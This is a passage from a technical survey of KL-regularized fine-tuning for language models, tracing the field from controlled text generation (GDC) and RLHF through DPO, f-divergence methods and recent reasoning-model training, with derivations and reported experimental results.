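An earlier attempt at unification, Dvijotham and Todorov's *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), extended the linear theory from KL to Rényi divergences, a wider family that includes KL as a special case. Bhole and colleagues keep KL and separate its two roles. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical algorithms to future work.

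They also connect optimism to the direction of the KL divergence, building on earlier work by Neumann and Lefebvre. When the target is the posterior over trajectories and the real dynamics are kept fixed, minimizing the reverse KL, KL(policy, target), gives the cautious policy in the third row of the table, while minimizing the forward KL, KL(target, policy), gives the optimistic policy in the first. Weighted regression on whole trajectories minimizes the forward KL, so it also produces optimistic policies. Of 1,000 drifting rafts, about 376 succeed, and 250 of those reach the dock by going left. A policy fitted to the successes therefore goes left about two-thirds of the time, even though half of the rafts that go left go over the waterfall.

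## The route through controlled text generation

Controlled text generation is research on steering what a trained language model writes, such as its topic, tone or vocabulary. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. They wanted half to be about women, with as little other change to the model as possible. This requirement applies to the model's output as a whole, so no single text can meet or break it. They called their method Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

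### The nearest distribution that meets the targets

The user expresses each requirement through a feature φ(y), a number computed from a text y. In this case φ(y) is 1 if a biography uses mainly female pronouns and 0 otherwise, so its average over the model's outputs is the share of women. A moment constraint fixes that average at a target μ. Many distributions satisfy a given set of constraints, and GDC selects the one closest to the reference:

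minimize KL(p, π0) subject to Σ p(y) φᵢ(y) = μᵢ for every feature i.

With a uniform reference, this is Jaynes's maximum entropy problem. Khalifa and colleagues took the solution from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space:

p(y) = π0(y) exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) ) / Z.

The weights λᵢ are whatever numbers make the averages come out right. To check that no other distribution does better, take any distribution c that meets the targets. Split log(c/π0) into log(c/p) plus log(p/π0), and average over samples from c:

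KL(c, π0) = KL(c, p) + Σ λᵢ μᵢ − log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every such c, because they depend on c only through the feature averages. Setting c = p shows that they sum to KL(p, π0). Every other such c is therefore farther from the reference than p, by exactly KL(c, p). Geometers call this the Pythagorean identity.

Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is log 12.5, or 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.76 times as probable, and every other biography becomes 0.54 times as probable. Proportions within each group do not change, and the divergence from the reference is 0.647.

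If the target for a yes-or-no feature is 1, every text must have the feature, and λ grows without bound. The solution becomes a filter, p(y) = π0(y) b(y) / Z, where b(y) is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it does not. The tilted distribution approaches this same distribution for pass-or-fail rewards as β falls to zero. Users can also combine the two kinds of constraint, for instance by requiring that every biography be about a scientist and that half be about women.

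### Estimating λ and training the model

With several overlapping features there is no formula for λ. Khalifa and colleagues draw 20,000 texts from the reference model once and give each text yⱼ the weight wⱼ = exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(yⱼ) ). The weighted average

Σ wⱼ φ(yⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

estimates what the feature's average would be under the solution with those values of λ. This technique is called importance sampling. Changing λ changes only the weights, so gradient descent can search for the right values without generating any more text. The search stops when the squared error falls below 0.01, which is a loose tolerance. With one constraint of 50%, it can stop at 40%.

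The result is a formula that can score any text but cannot write one. To obtain a model that writes, GDC uses the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman had introduced in 2019. DPG minimizes the forward KL, KL(p, π), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇ KL(p, π) = − E[ (p(y)/q(y)) ∇ log π(y) ],

where the average is over texts from any proposal distribution q that can produce every text p can. Each step makes the sampled texts more probable, with the largest increases for those that q produces too rarely. The unknown Z only rescales the step. The proposal starts as the reference model, and the algorithm replaces it with the current policy whenever the policy appears closer to p. In tests with single words of different frequencies, this replacement made training much faster, especially for the rarest words.

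### What the experiments found

Khalifa and colleagues first tested GDC on the smallest GPT-2 with 17 requirements, each in a separate experiment where every text had to meet it. Nine were single words, four were word lists and four were classifier labels such as "very positive". They compared GDC with three reinforcement learning baselines. The first was rewarded only for meeting the requirement and soon produced strings of repeated words. The second used the unnormalized target π0(y)b(y) as its reward, and in the "very positive" test all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence. The third was the KL-penalized method that Ziegler and colleagues had applied to human preferences in 2019. It met the requirements slightly more often than GDC on average, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. In the "very positive" test, two sentences made up 80% of its samples.

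GDC came closest to the filtered distribution, but it was trained to approach that distribution, and it processed 2,048 texts per batch, compared with 256 for the baselines. The diversity results are better evidence for GDC because it does not optimize those measures directly.

GDC did not make every output satisfy the constraint. To find out why, the researchers generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and used most of them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of GPT-2. When the model performed best on held-out texts, only 56% of its outputs contained the word, and higher rates came with memorization of the training texts. Since supervised fine-tuning also fell short, the difficulty isn't specific to GDC.

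Requirements on proportions had similar shortfalls:

| Requirements imposed together | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| and science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| and business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| and sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| and scientists only | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The loose tolerance for λ may explain much of the first gap. It cannot explain all of the 20-point gap for science, so part of that gap must have arisen in training.

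### A proportion as a reward

These last experiments had no reinforcement learning baseline, because an ordinary reward cannot specify a proportion. If each text has a fixed reward and women's biographies get a higher reward than others, the expected reward increases linearly with the share of women and is highest at 100%. If the rewards are equal, every share is equally good.

A KL penalty changes this. Once λ is known, GDC's solution is the tilted distribution for the reward

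r(y) = β Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y).

At β = 1, if each biography of a woman earns a reward of 2.53, half the biographies at the optimum are about women. That value is right only for this reference model. About 18.6% of the biographies in English Wikipedia are about women, according to a 2015 study that Khalifa and colleagues cite. For a reference model with that share, the same reward would give 74%, and the correct reward would be 1.48. A reward that scores texts one at a time can therefore produce a chosen proportion, but finding the right reward requires solving GDC's problem first.

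Khalifa and colleagues knew of part of this connection. Their appendix compares GDC with Ziegler's method and notes that the optimum of Ziegler's method is a tilted distribution. Only while preparing their final version did they learn of related work from 2001, in which Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu built exponential models of whole sentences without neural networks.

### Two papers that joined the lines

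In 2022, Korbak and colleagues, including two of the inventors of GDC, worked out the relationship to reinforcement learning. Their Theorem 1 is the equivalence from the first section: within any family of policies, the one with the highest KL-penalized reward has the smallest reverse KL to the tilted distribution. RLHF is therefore a way to match a distribution, although its users specify a reward and a value of β and may never write down the target.

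They also asked whether GDC's training step is reward maximization in disguise. When the samples come from the policy, the DPG gradient looks like an ordinary policy gradient with the reward P(y)/π(y), where P is the unnormalized target. But the average of this quantity under the policy is

Σ π(y) P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z,

which is the same for every policy that can produce all the texts. There is nothing to maximize. The reward changes as the policy changes, and the true gradient of its average has a second term that exactly cancels the first. DPG follows the first term alone, which leads toward the target. The resemblance was still useful, since it let the researchers borrow a noise-reduction technique from reinforcement learning.

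*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes both 2022 papers, concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is "strictly more general". Distribution matching is more general as a method, because it lets one choose the divergence and state the target directly, but it hardly enlarges the set of possible targets. Any target p that gives every text positive probability is the tilted distribution for the reward β log [p(y)/π0(y)]. A filter, which gives some texts zero probability, is a limiting case.

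### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong frame

Korbak, Perez and Buckley drew the stronger conclusion, described in the first section, that fine-tuning is Bayesian inference and that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for it. They call their argument a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for using two patients with opposite deficits to show that two abilities are separate. Their opposite cases are plain reward maximization, which degenerates, and GDC, which works well without maximizing a reward. They therefore credit the divergence for RLHF's success.

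They also argue that calling the method "reinforcement learning" only redescribes it. One can always move the KL penalty into the reward, but nothing in reinforcement learning justifies choosing that reward, whereas it follows directly from Bayesian inference. The redescription also fails for GDC, because its forward KL is an average over samples from the target, not from the policy.

The evidence for the dissociation is weaker than it appears. GDC succeeded with small models and with features that a program or classifier could check, not with human preferences. In the same experiments, Ziegler's method included the divergence in its objective but still lost much of its diversity in 5 of 17 tests, so the divergence alone does not guarantee a good result. Both successful approaches also keep the policy near the pretrained model, which small updates and early stopping can do without any divergence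 in the objective. The results are therefore compatible with the simpler explanation that success depends on staying close to the pretrained model, by whatever method.

Other critics don't think collapse is a fault. If one answer is best given the information the model has, they say, the model should give it every time. In the example of the three replies to a request for directions, the tilted distribution at β = 1 still gives the brush-off 18% of the time, which doesn't help the person asking. Randomness does help when a system makes many attempts without remembering the earlier ones, but the right reward there is for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts failed, and that reward already favours variety. On this view, staying close to web text is a shortcut that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up with, and a better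 reward would make it unnecessary.

There are two replies. First, feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complicated claim is true, may never be good enough to optimize without restraint, in which case staying close to existing text remains a safeguard. Second, some users want a predictor rather than a decision-maker. A model of what people would write, given that the text is accurate, should be as varied as such texts are, so the posterior is itself the goal. The disagreement is partly about what language models are for, which cannot be settled by a theorem about the objective. The critics' position is stronger for agents that act in an environment, where users usually want the best action in each situation.

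### Other divergences from the same target

If the target and the method of approaching it are separate choices, one can keep the target and change the divergence. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, did this for a whole family at once. An f-divergence is

D(π, p) = Σ p(y) f( π(y)/p(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL. They proved that the gradient is always

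∇ D(π, p) = E[ f′( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ],

averaged over the policy's own samples. Any divergence in the family can therefore use the machinery of policy gradients, with −f′(π/p) in the place of the reward. The first choice of f recovers RLHF's update and the second GDC's.

The next table gives this substitute reward for a text that is 100 times more probable under the target than under the policy, and for one that is 100 times less probable. Constants shift the KL rows so that the reward is zero when the policy and the target give a text the same probability.

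| Divergence | Text 100 times too rare | Text 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | 4.61 | −4.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.92 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Training with the forward KL is noisy because one rare text can dominate a batch. The reverse KL gives an infinite penalty to any text that has zero probability under the target, so it cannot be used with a filter. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

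Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on 13 tasks. On the word requirements, the forward KL used in the original GDC did worst, even when they measured success by the forward KL. On a sentiment task with an RLHF-style target, the reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text, and did not reduce the other three divergences. Jensen–Shannon gave one of the best available trade-offs between alignment and diversity in every experiment they compared. The ranking on the sentiment task held as models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

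Part of the difference comes from training, not from the best attainable policy. With targets that the model could represent exactly, all the divergences had the same optimum, yet the forward KL still lagged. The reverse KL lost variety early and then recovered it.

### Successors for reasoning models

Interest in this line grew again when laboratories began training models on mathematics and code with automatic pass-or-fail checks. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use GDC's filter as the target, so that only correct answers remain, in their original proportions. Z is then the reference model's pass rate on the problem. Their method, α-DPG, uses the reward

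[ (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α),

which moves from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. In practice they drop the constant factor 1/(1−α) and cap the reward at 10.

Suppose two correct proofs each have probability 0.1 in the target, but the policy gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.01. At α = 0.25, the first gets a reward of −0.70 and the second 4.62, so training moves their probabilities toward the target. At α = 0.999, their rewards are only −0.002 and 0.002. A wrong proof gets −1 in both cases. Near α = 1, the reward therefore depends almost entirely on whether a proof is correct, and the method becomes ordinary training on a pass-or-fail reward.

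The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested it on 200 more. The model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, solved far more problems on the first attempt than the original model, but the original caught up by 16 attempts. The model trained with α-DPG at α = 0.25 beat the original at every number of attempts and solved the most problems within 256 attempts. At α = 0.999, α-DPG produced a model similar to the GRPO one, and both could no longer solve many problems that the original solved occasionally.

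Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL. Their comparison supports this only in part, because most of the reinforcement learning baselines set β to zero and so had no unique target distribution. A version of GRPO with β = 0.1, which minimizes a reverse KL to a tilted distribution, preserved diversity much better. Like α-DPG at α = 0.25, it made only three problems unsolvable. Removing the KL penalty may therefore matter as much as the direction of the divergence. The experiments cover one model and one kind of task.

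*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also proposes other f-divergences for reasoning models, but in a different place. It replaces the penalty for leaving the reference, for example with β KL(π0, π), and this changes the target itself. A short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier gives the new optimum,

π(y) = β π0(y) / (ν − r(y)),

where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is not a tilted distribution, and it gives up poor outputs much more slowly. In the three-reply example at β = 0.1, the brush-off keeps a probability of 2.5%, compared with about five in a billion under the tilted distribution. The slow decline protects rare correct solutions and also preserves errors.

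*Right in the Right Way* (2026) takes the distribution to match from human demonstrations instead of a pretrained model. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets a score between 0 and 1 from a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish human answers from the policy's. The objective is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely the correct answers resemble human ones. The score must be positive, because a policy could otherwise improve its objective by answering incorrectly more often.

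*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original problem of proportions. For each prompt, the method samples a group of answers, sorts them into categories and rewards answers in categories that are too rare. With a forward KL, the reward is the target share of the answer's category divided by its observed share, minus 1. The forward and reverse KL rewards are the ones in Go and colleagues' theorem, with category shares replacing text probabilities.

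They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to spread its mathematical solutions over five human languages and its programs over five programming languages. Training for correctness alone had pushed it toward Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on another and Python for code. The frequency rewards moved the language shares toward the targets but reduced accuracy somewhat. When the target was uneven, the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards brought the shares closer to it than a reward based on the simple difference between target and observed shares.

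The method never computes λ, but it has an equivalent. Leaving correctness aside, if a KL penalty with coefficient β is added, the ideal optimum is again the starting model reweighted by exp(λ) for each category, where λ is that category's final reward divided by β. GDC finds the weights first and then trains, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues adjust the reward during training until the shares settle. Both approaches need examples of what they are meant to increase. A category that never appears in a group receives no reward, and the original model wrote almost all its solutions in English, so the researchers first had to use supervised training to teach it to use all five languages.

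## The route through human feedback and preference learning

RLHF took its KL penalty from optimal control, by way of a system that composed melodies. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2016) began with a recurrent neural network trained on existing music to predict the next note. The network's melodies wandered and repeated notes too often. Rules of music theory can catch such faults but cannot capture everything that makes a melody pleasing, so training on the rules alone risked overwriting what the network had learned from real music.

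The researchers kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference and maximized

E[r]/c − KL(π, π0),

which is the KL-regularized objective at β = c, divided by c. They described this as a KL control problem and cited Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. As with text, the dynamics are deterministic.

Sequence Tutor also adapted two learning algorithms from the KL-control literature, G-learning and Rawlik and colleagues' Ψ-learning. Ψ-learning uses the previous policy as the reference, and G-learning uses a uniform policy. Sequence Tutor instead used a fixed pretrained model, so that the penalty would preserve what the model had learned from data.

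The simplest variant tested in Sequence Tutor added log π0 to the reward and left out the rest of the KL term. For the three replies of the first section at β = 1, this gives scores of −0.693, −0.204 and 0.391, so the best policy always gives the exact answer. The full penalty also subtracts log π, which rewards entropy and spreads the probability out again. Listeners rated Sequence Tutor's melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. In a second application, the method generated strings that describe drug-like molecules, and more of the outputs were valid.

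### Three reasons for the penalty

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to large language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They credited the penalty to Jaques, who had by then also applied the method to dialogue. They learned the reward from human comparisons, following a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 generated four continuations of a passage, a person picked the best, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. They then subtracted β log [π(y)/π0(y)] from each predicted reward and trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

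They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to the texts the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task's definition. People judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

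Only the first and third reasons would apply to a perfect reward model. Collecting new human judgments as the policy changes, and retraining the reward model on them, can also address the second. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made little difference for style but mattered for summarization. Even with retraining, their summarizer for news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. A penalty for moving away from GPT-2 cannot correct this kind of failure, because it comes from what the labelers reward.

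Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore fixed the distance and let β vary:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β (1 + 0.1 e).

If the policy is too far from the reference, the controller raises the penalty coefficient β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. This makes the penalty act like a constraint, as in relative entropy policy search. The ideal solution is still a tilted distribution, but the controller now sets β instead of the user.

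### A test against the known optimum

Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training comes to that ideal by replacing the human judges with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They used its log odds that a text was positive as the true reward. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was given an excerpt from a book and generated the next 24 tokens. Training with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's reward.

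Because the reward was known, the researchers also knew that the best policy was the tilted distribution. They estimated its average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β), much as Kappen had weighted uncontrolled paths. Policies trained with PPO on two million continuations, as in the main experiments, earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap.

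So a run that optimizes the right objective can still stop far from the tilted distribution. The check also worked only at small divergences, because the number of samples that reweighting needs grows roughly as exp(KL), from about 3,000 per prompt at a divergence of 8 to 22,000 at 10. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 in their main sentiment task. In that task, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model that labelers preferred to the original 88% of the time.

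Later RLHF kept the formula but usually changed the reference. Developers first train the pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then penalize departures from the fine-tuned model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the standard arrangement. In Bayesian terms, the prior changes from a model of general text to a model of good answers.

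### From comparisons to a policy in one step

Most RLHF reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, named after the authors of a 1952 paper. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a over b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

In the three-reply example, people would prefer the exact answer to the brush-off 88.1% of the time, because its reward is 2 higher, and to the vague answer 73.1% of the time, because its reward is 1 higher. Ziegler's four-way choice extends the same rule to four replies. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

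RLHF fits r to the comparisons and then trains a policy against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues released on 29 May 2023, merges the two steps. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the objective,

π⋆(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives

log π⋆(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z,

and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [ π⋆(y)/π0(y) ] + β log Z.

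Any reward can therefore be read off from its own optimal policy, up to the constant β log Z, which nobody can compute. But both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and so have the same Z. Let w be the answer that the person preferred and l the other one. Subtracting their rewards removes the constant:

r(w) − r(l) = β log [ π⋆(w)/π0(w) ] − β log [ π⋆(l)/π0(l) ].

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. The last step is to replace π⋆ with the policy being trained and maximize the probability of the observed choices, which means minimizing

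L(π) = − E[ log σ( β log [π(w)/π0(w)] − β log [π(l)/π0(l)] ) ],

where the average is over the recorded comparisons. This is an ordinary classification loss. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

The algebra holds for the three replies. At β = 1, the exact answer has probability 0.529 in the tilted distribution and 0.2 in the reference, and the brush-off has probability 0.179 in the tilted distribution and 0.5 in the reference. The difference between their log ratios is log(0.529/0.2) − log(0.179/0.5) = 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, which is also the difference between their rewards. Each log ratio is the reply's reward minus log Z, which is 1.027, giving 2 − 1.027 = 0.973 for the exact answer and 0 − 1.027 = −1.027 for the brush-off.

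Gradient descent moves the policy toward this optimum by raising log π(w) and lowering log π(l) for each comparison. The strength of each update is β times the probability, under the reward implied by the current policy, that the person would prefer the response they rejected. At the optimum in the example, that probability is 0.119 when the person chose the exact answer, which happens in 0.881 of the comparisons. It is 0.881 when they chose the brush-off, which happens in the other 0.119. The two kinds of comparison push in opposite directions with equal total strength, so the average gradient is zero.

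### What the comparisons leave open

This balance requires that people sometimes disagree. If every recorded comparison favors the exact answer, the loss keeps falling as the brush-off's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model has the same weakness, since the difference between the rewards it gives the two answers can grow without limit. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

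The loss also does not constrain the total probability of answers that nobody compared. Suppose the data compare only the exact answer and the brush-off, in the proportions above. A policy that gives the vague answer with probability 0.990, the exact one with 0.0074 and the brush-off with 0.0025 has the same loss as the tilted distribution, because the ratio of exact answers to brush-offs is the same in both.

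Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalized this observation in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They proved that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Their counterexample has three outputs and a single comparison between the first two. DPO can put a probability of 0.9 on the third output, but PPO cannot, because the reference policy gives that output a probability of zero.

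The theorem depends on that zero probability. A neural language model gives every text some probability, however small, so any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the tilted distribution for some reward that fits the comparisons equally well. In theory, PPO and DPO then have the same set of solutions, but their training selects among them differently. PPO generates answers missing from the comparisons, scores them with a reward model that has generalized from other data, and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO never generates them. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, where the data covered only some of the pairs, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the uncovered responses improbable.

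### How DPO and PPO compared in practice

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and that it matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO's training was also much simpler, and the method spread quickly, especially in academic work.

Two comparisons in 2024 favored PPO over DPO. Xu and colleagues found a moderate advantage in dialogue. When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. The gap was far wider on competitive programming problems. With a 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 22.4% of the CodeContests test problems, while DPO solved none and often produced meaningless code. Supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2%.

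Much of DPO's trouble came from a mismatch between the model and the data. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. Training the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Repeating DPO on new answers, written by the latest model and labeled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. This was slightly above PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's answers were much more helpful. Generating new answers fixed one of the two failures, but it required a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

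PPO's results depended just as much on implementation details. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a basic version with a batch size of 64 cut the success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the training signal restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and updating the reference as a slow moving average of the policy raised it to 44.4%. The last change also alters the optimization problem, because the policy no longer has a fixed tilted distribution to approach when the reference moves.

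Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison. They started from one 13-billion-parameter model, which averaged 56.8 over their benchmarks, and gave both methods exactly the same preference data:

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
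| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any other dataset. A larger reward model raised PPO's score on a set of school math problems from 53 to 58 but hardly changed the overall average. Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and both found that PPO can do better from the same comparisons, though the size of its advantage depends heavily on the task.

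### Inverse Preference Learning

A few days before DPO appeared, Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, had removed the reward model from a neighboring problem. They worked on simulated robots, where people compare short segments of behavior. The usual approach fits a reward to each step so that the preferred segment has the higher total, and then runs reinforcement learning. Hejna and Sadigh noticed that the second stage already trains a Q-function, Q(s,a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and that for a fixed policy the Q-function determines the reward:

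r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) ],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. They substituted the right-hand side for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fitted Q directly to the comparisons. The KL-regularized version takes its policy from the tilted distribution,

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / β ).

Both methods express the reward through whatever the second stage trains, the policy in DPO and the Q-function in Inverse Preference Learning. Combining the last two equations shows how they are related. With γ = 1 and deterministic steps, the reward of one step is

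r(s,a) = β log [ π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ] + V(s) − V(s′).

The values cancel when summed over a segment, except at its two ends. Two complete texts that answer the same prompt have the same starting value, β log Z, and nothing follows their last token, so the comparison depends only on the log ratios, which gives the DPO loss. Robot segments can start and end anywhere, so the values at their ends do not cancel, and Hejna and Sadigh have to estimate them.

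Inverse Preference Learning concludes that DPO is a special case of its method, in which the choices being compared are single steps from a shared starting state. This is mathematically correct, but it needs some qualification as a historical claim. The comparison appears in a revised version that cites work from October 2023, so it is not evidence that the researchers had seen the connection in May. The main experiments also estimated V with a rule that does not come from the KL-regularized objective, though they kept the exponential form of the policy. Language models were left to future work. DPO has a narrower scope, but it trains the policy directly in one stage, whereas Inverse Preference Learning alternates between fitting Q and V and then extracts a policy.

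Inverse Preference Learning matched or beat a comparable method with a reward model on six of eight robotics and locomotion datasets. Its implied rewards could grow without limit, as DPO's can when comparisons are unanimous, so Hejna and Sadigh added a penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, the score on one locomotion task fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

An earlier paper linked the two groups. Hejna wrote it with Stefano Ermon, who also co-wrote the DPO paper, and it supplied the KL-regularized version of Inverse Preference Learning. Both methods could therefore draw on the same formula for the optimal policy.

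Other researchers were also trying to avoid reward models or reinforcement learning in 2023. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) learned policies directly from preferences in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Liu and colleagues describe three methods for language models from the same period, SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO, which train a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. None of these three losses contains a ratio to a reference model. Inverting the regularized optimum was a more specific idea than the widespread wish to simplify RLHF.

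### Preferences as evidence of success

A year later, *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) again connected preference learning to control as inference. It started from Dayan and Hinton's 1997 work instead of from RLHF. Each output y has a probability of success, p(success|y), where success means that a person approves of the output. The goal is a policy whose outputs succeed as often as possible.

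Their method alternates between two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule to the reference model and obtains the distribution of its successful outputs, π0(y) p(success|y)/Z. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(r/β), this is the tilted distribution. The second step fits the policy to that distribution by maximizing

(1/Z) Σ π0(y) p(success|y) log π(y),

which minimizes the forward KL. With only yes-or-no labels, this amounts to supervised training on the approved answers, and the rejected ones go to waste.

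To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced p(success|y) with 1 − p(failure|y). The sum splits into two parts:

−(1/Z) Σ π0(y) p(failure|y) log π(y) + (1/Z) Σ π0(y) log π(y).

The first part lowers the probability of failures. The second is −KL(π0, π)/Z plus a constant, so the objective penalizes departures from the reference model without a separate penalty term. This KL term runs in the opposite direction to RLHF's, since it averages over the reference model's outputs and penalizes the policy for giving them low probability.

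The penalty is essential when the data contain only rejections. With the success probabilities from the first section (0.135, 0.368 and 1), the reference model fails 62.2% of the time, and 69.5% of those failures are brush-offs. Suppose training lowers the average log-probability of the failures and subtracts KL(π0, π) with its own weight. At a weight of 1.61, the optimum is exactly the tilted distribution, even without any labeled successes. Below 1.39 there is no optimum, because the objective increases without bound as the brush-off's probability goes to zero. Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw the same instability in their experiments when the weight was too low.

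Unlike DPO, the method does not need paired examples. In a robot stacking task, imitating all the recorded data earned a reward of 24. Adding approved examples raised it to 26, adding rejected examples instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, the method was competitive with DPO. The labels in that test came from a reward model that ranked four answers to each prompt, so the result does not show how well the method learns from people's unpaired judgments.

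### The penalty in current training

By 2025, the KL penalty had become one of several options in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Liu and colleagues still gave the KL-regularized objective as the standard formula for RLHF. The newer algorithms they list, including GRPO, aim to remove PPO's value network to save memory, but not the reference model.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does change how the penalty works. Instead of subtracting a log ratio from the reward, it adds a term to the loss at each token. With t = π0/π for the sampled token, the term is

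t − log t − 1.

The penalty's average over the policy's samples is KL(π, π0), as intended. Its gradient for a given sample, however, is (1 − t) ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π0, π). At each token, training therefore penalizes the forward divergence from the reference, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues' objective does, and the optimum is not a tilted distribution. As the previous section showed, the probability of poor outputs falls much more slowly under this kind of penalty.

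Developers of reasoning models have mostly weakened the KL penalty or dropped it. For R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained on problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a divergence of 10 reduces it by only 0.01. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no KL term, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 that Lambert describes have no KL term either.

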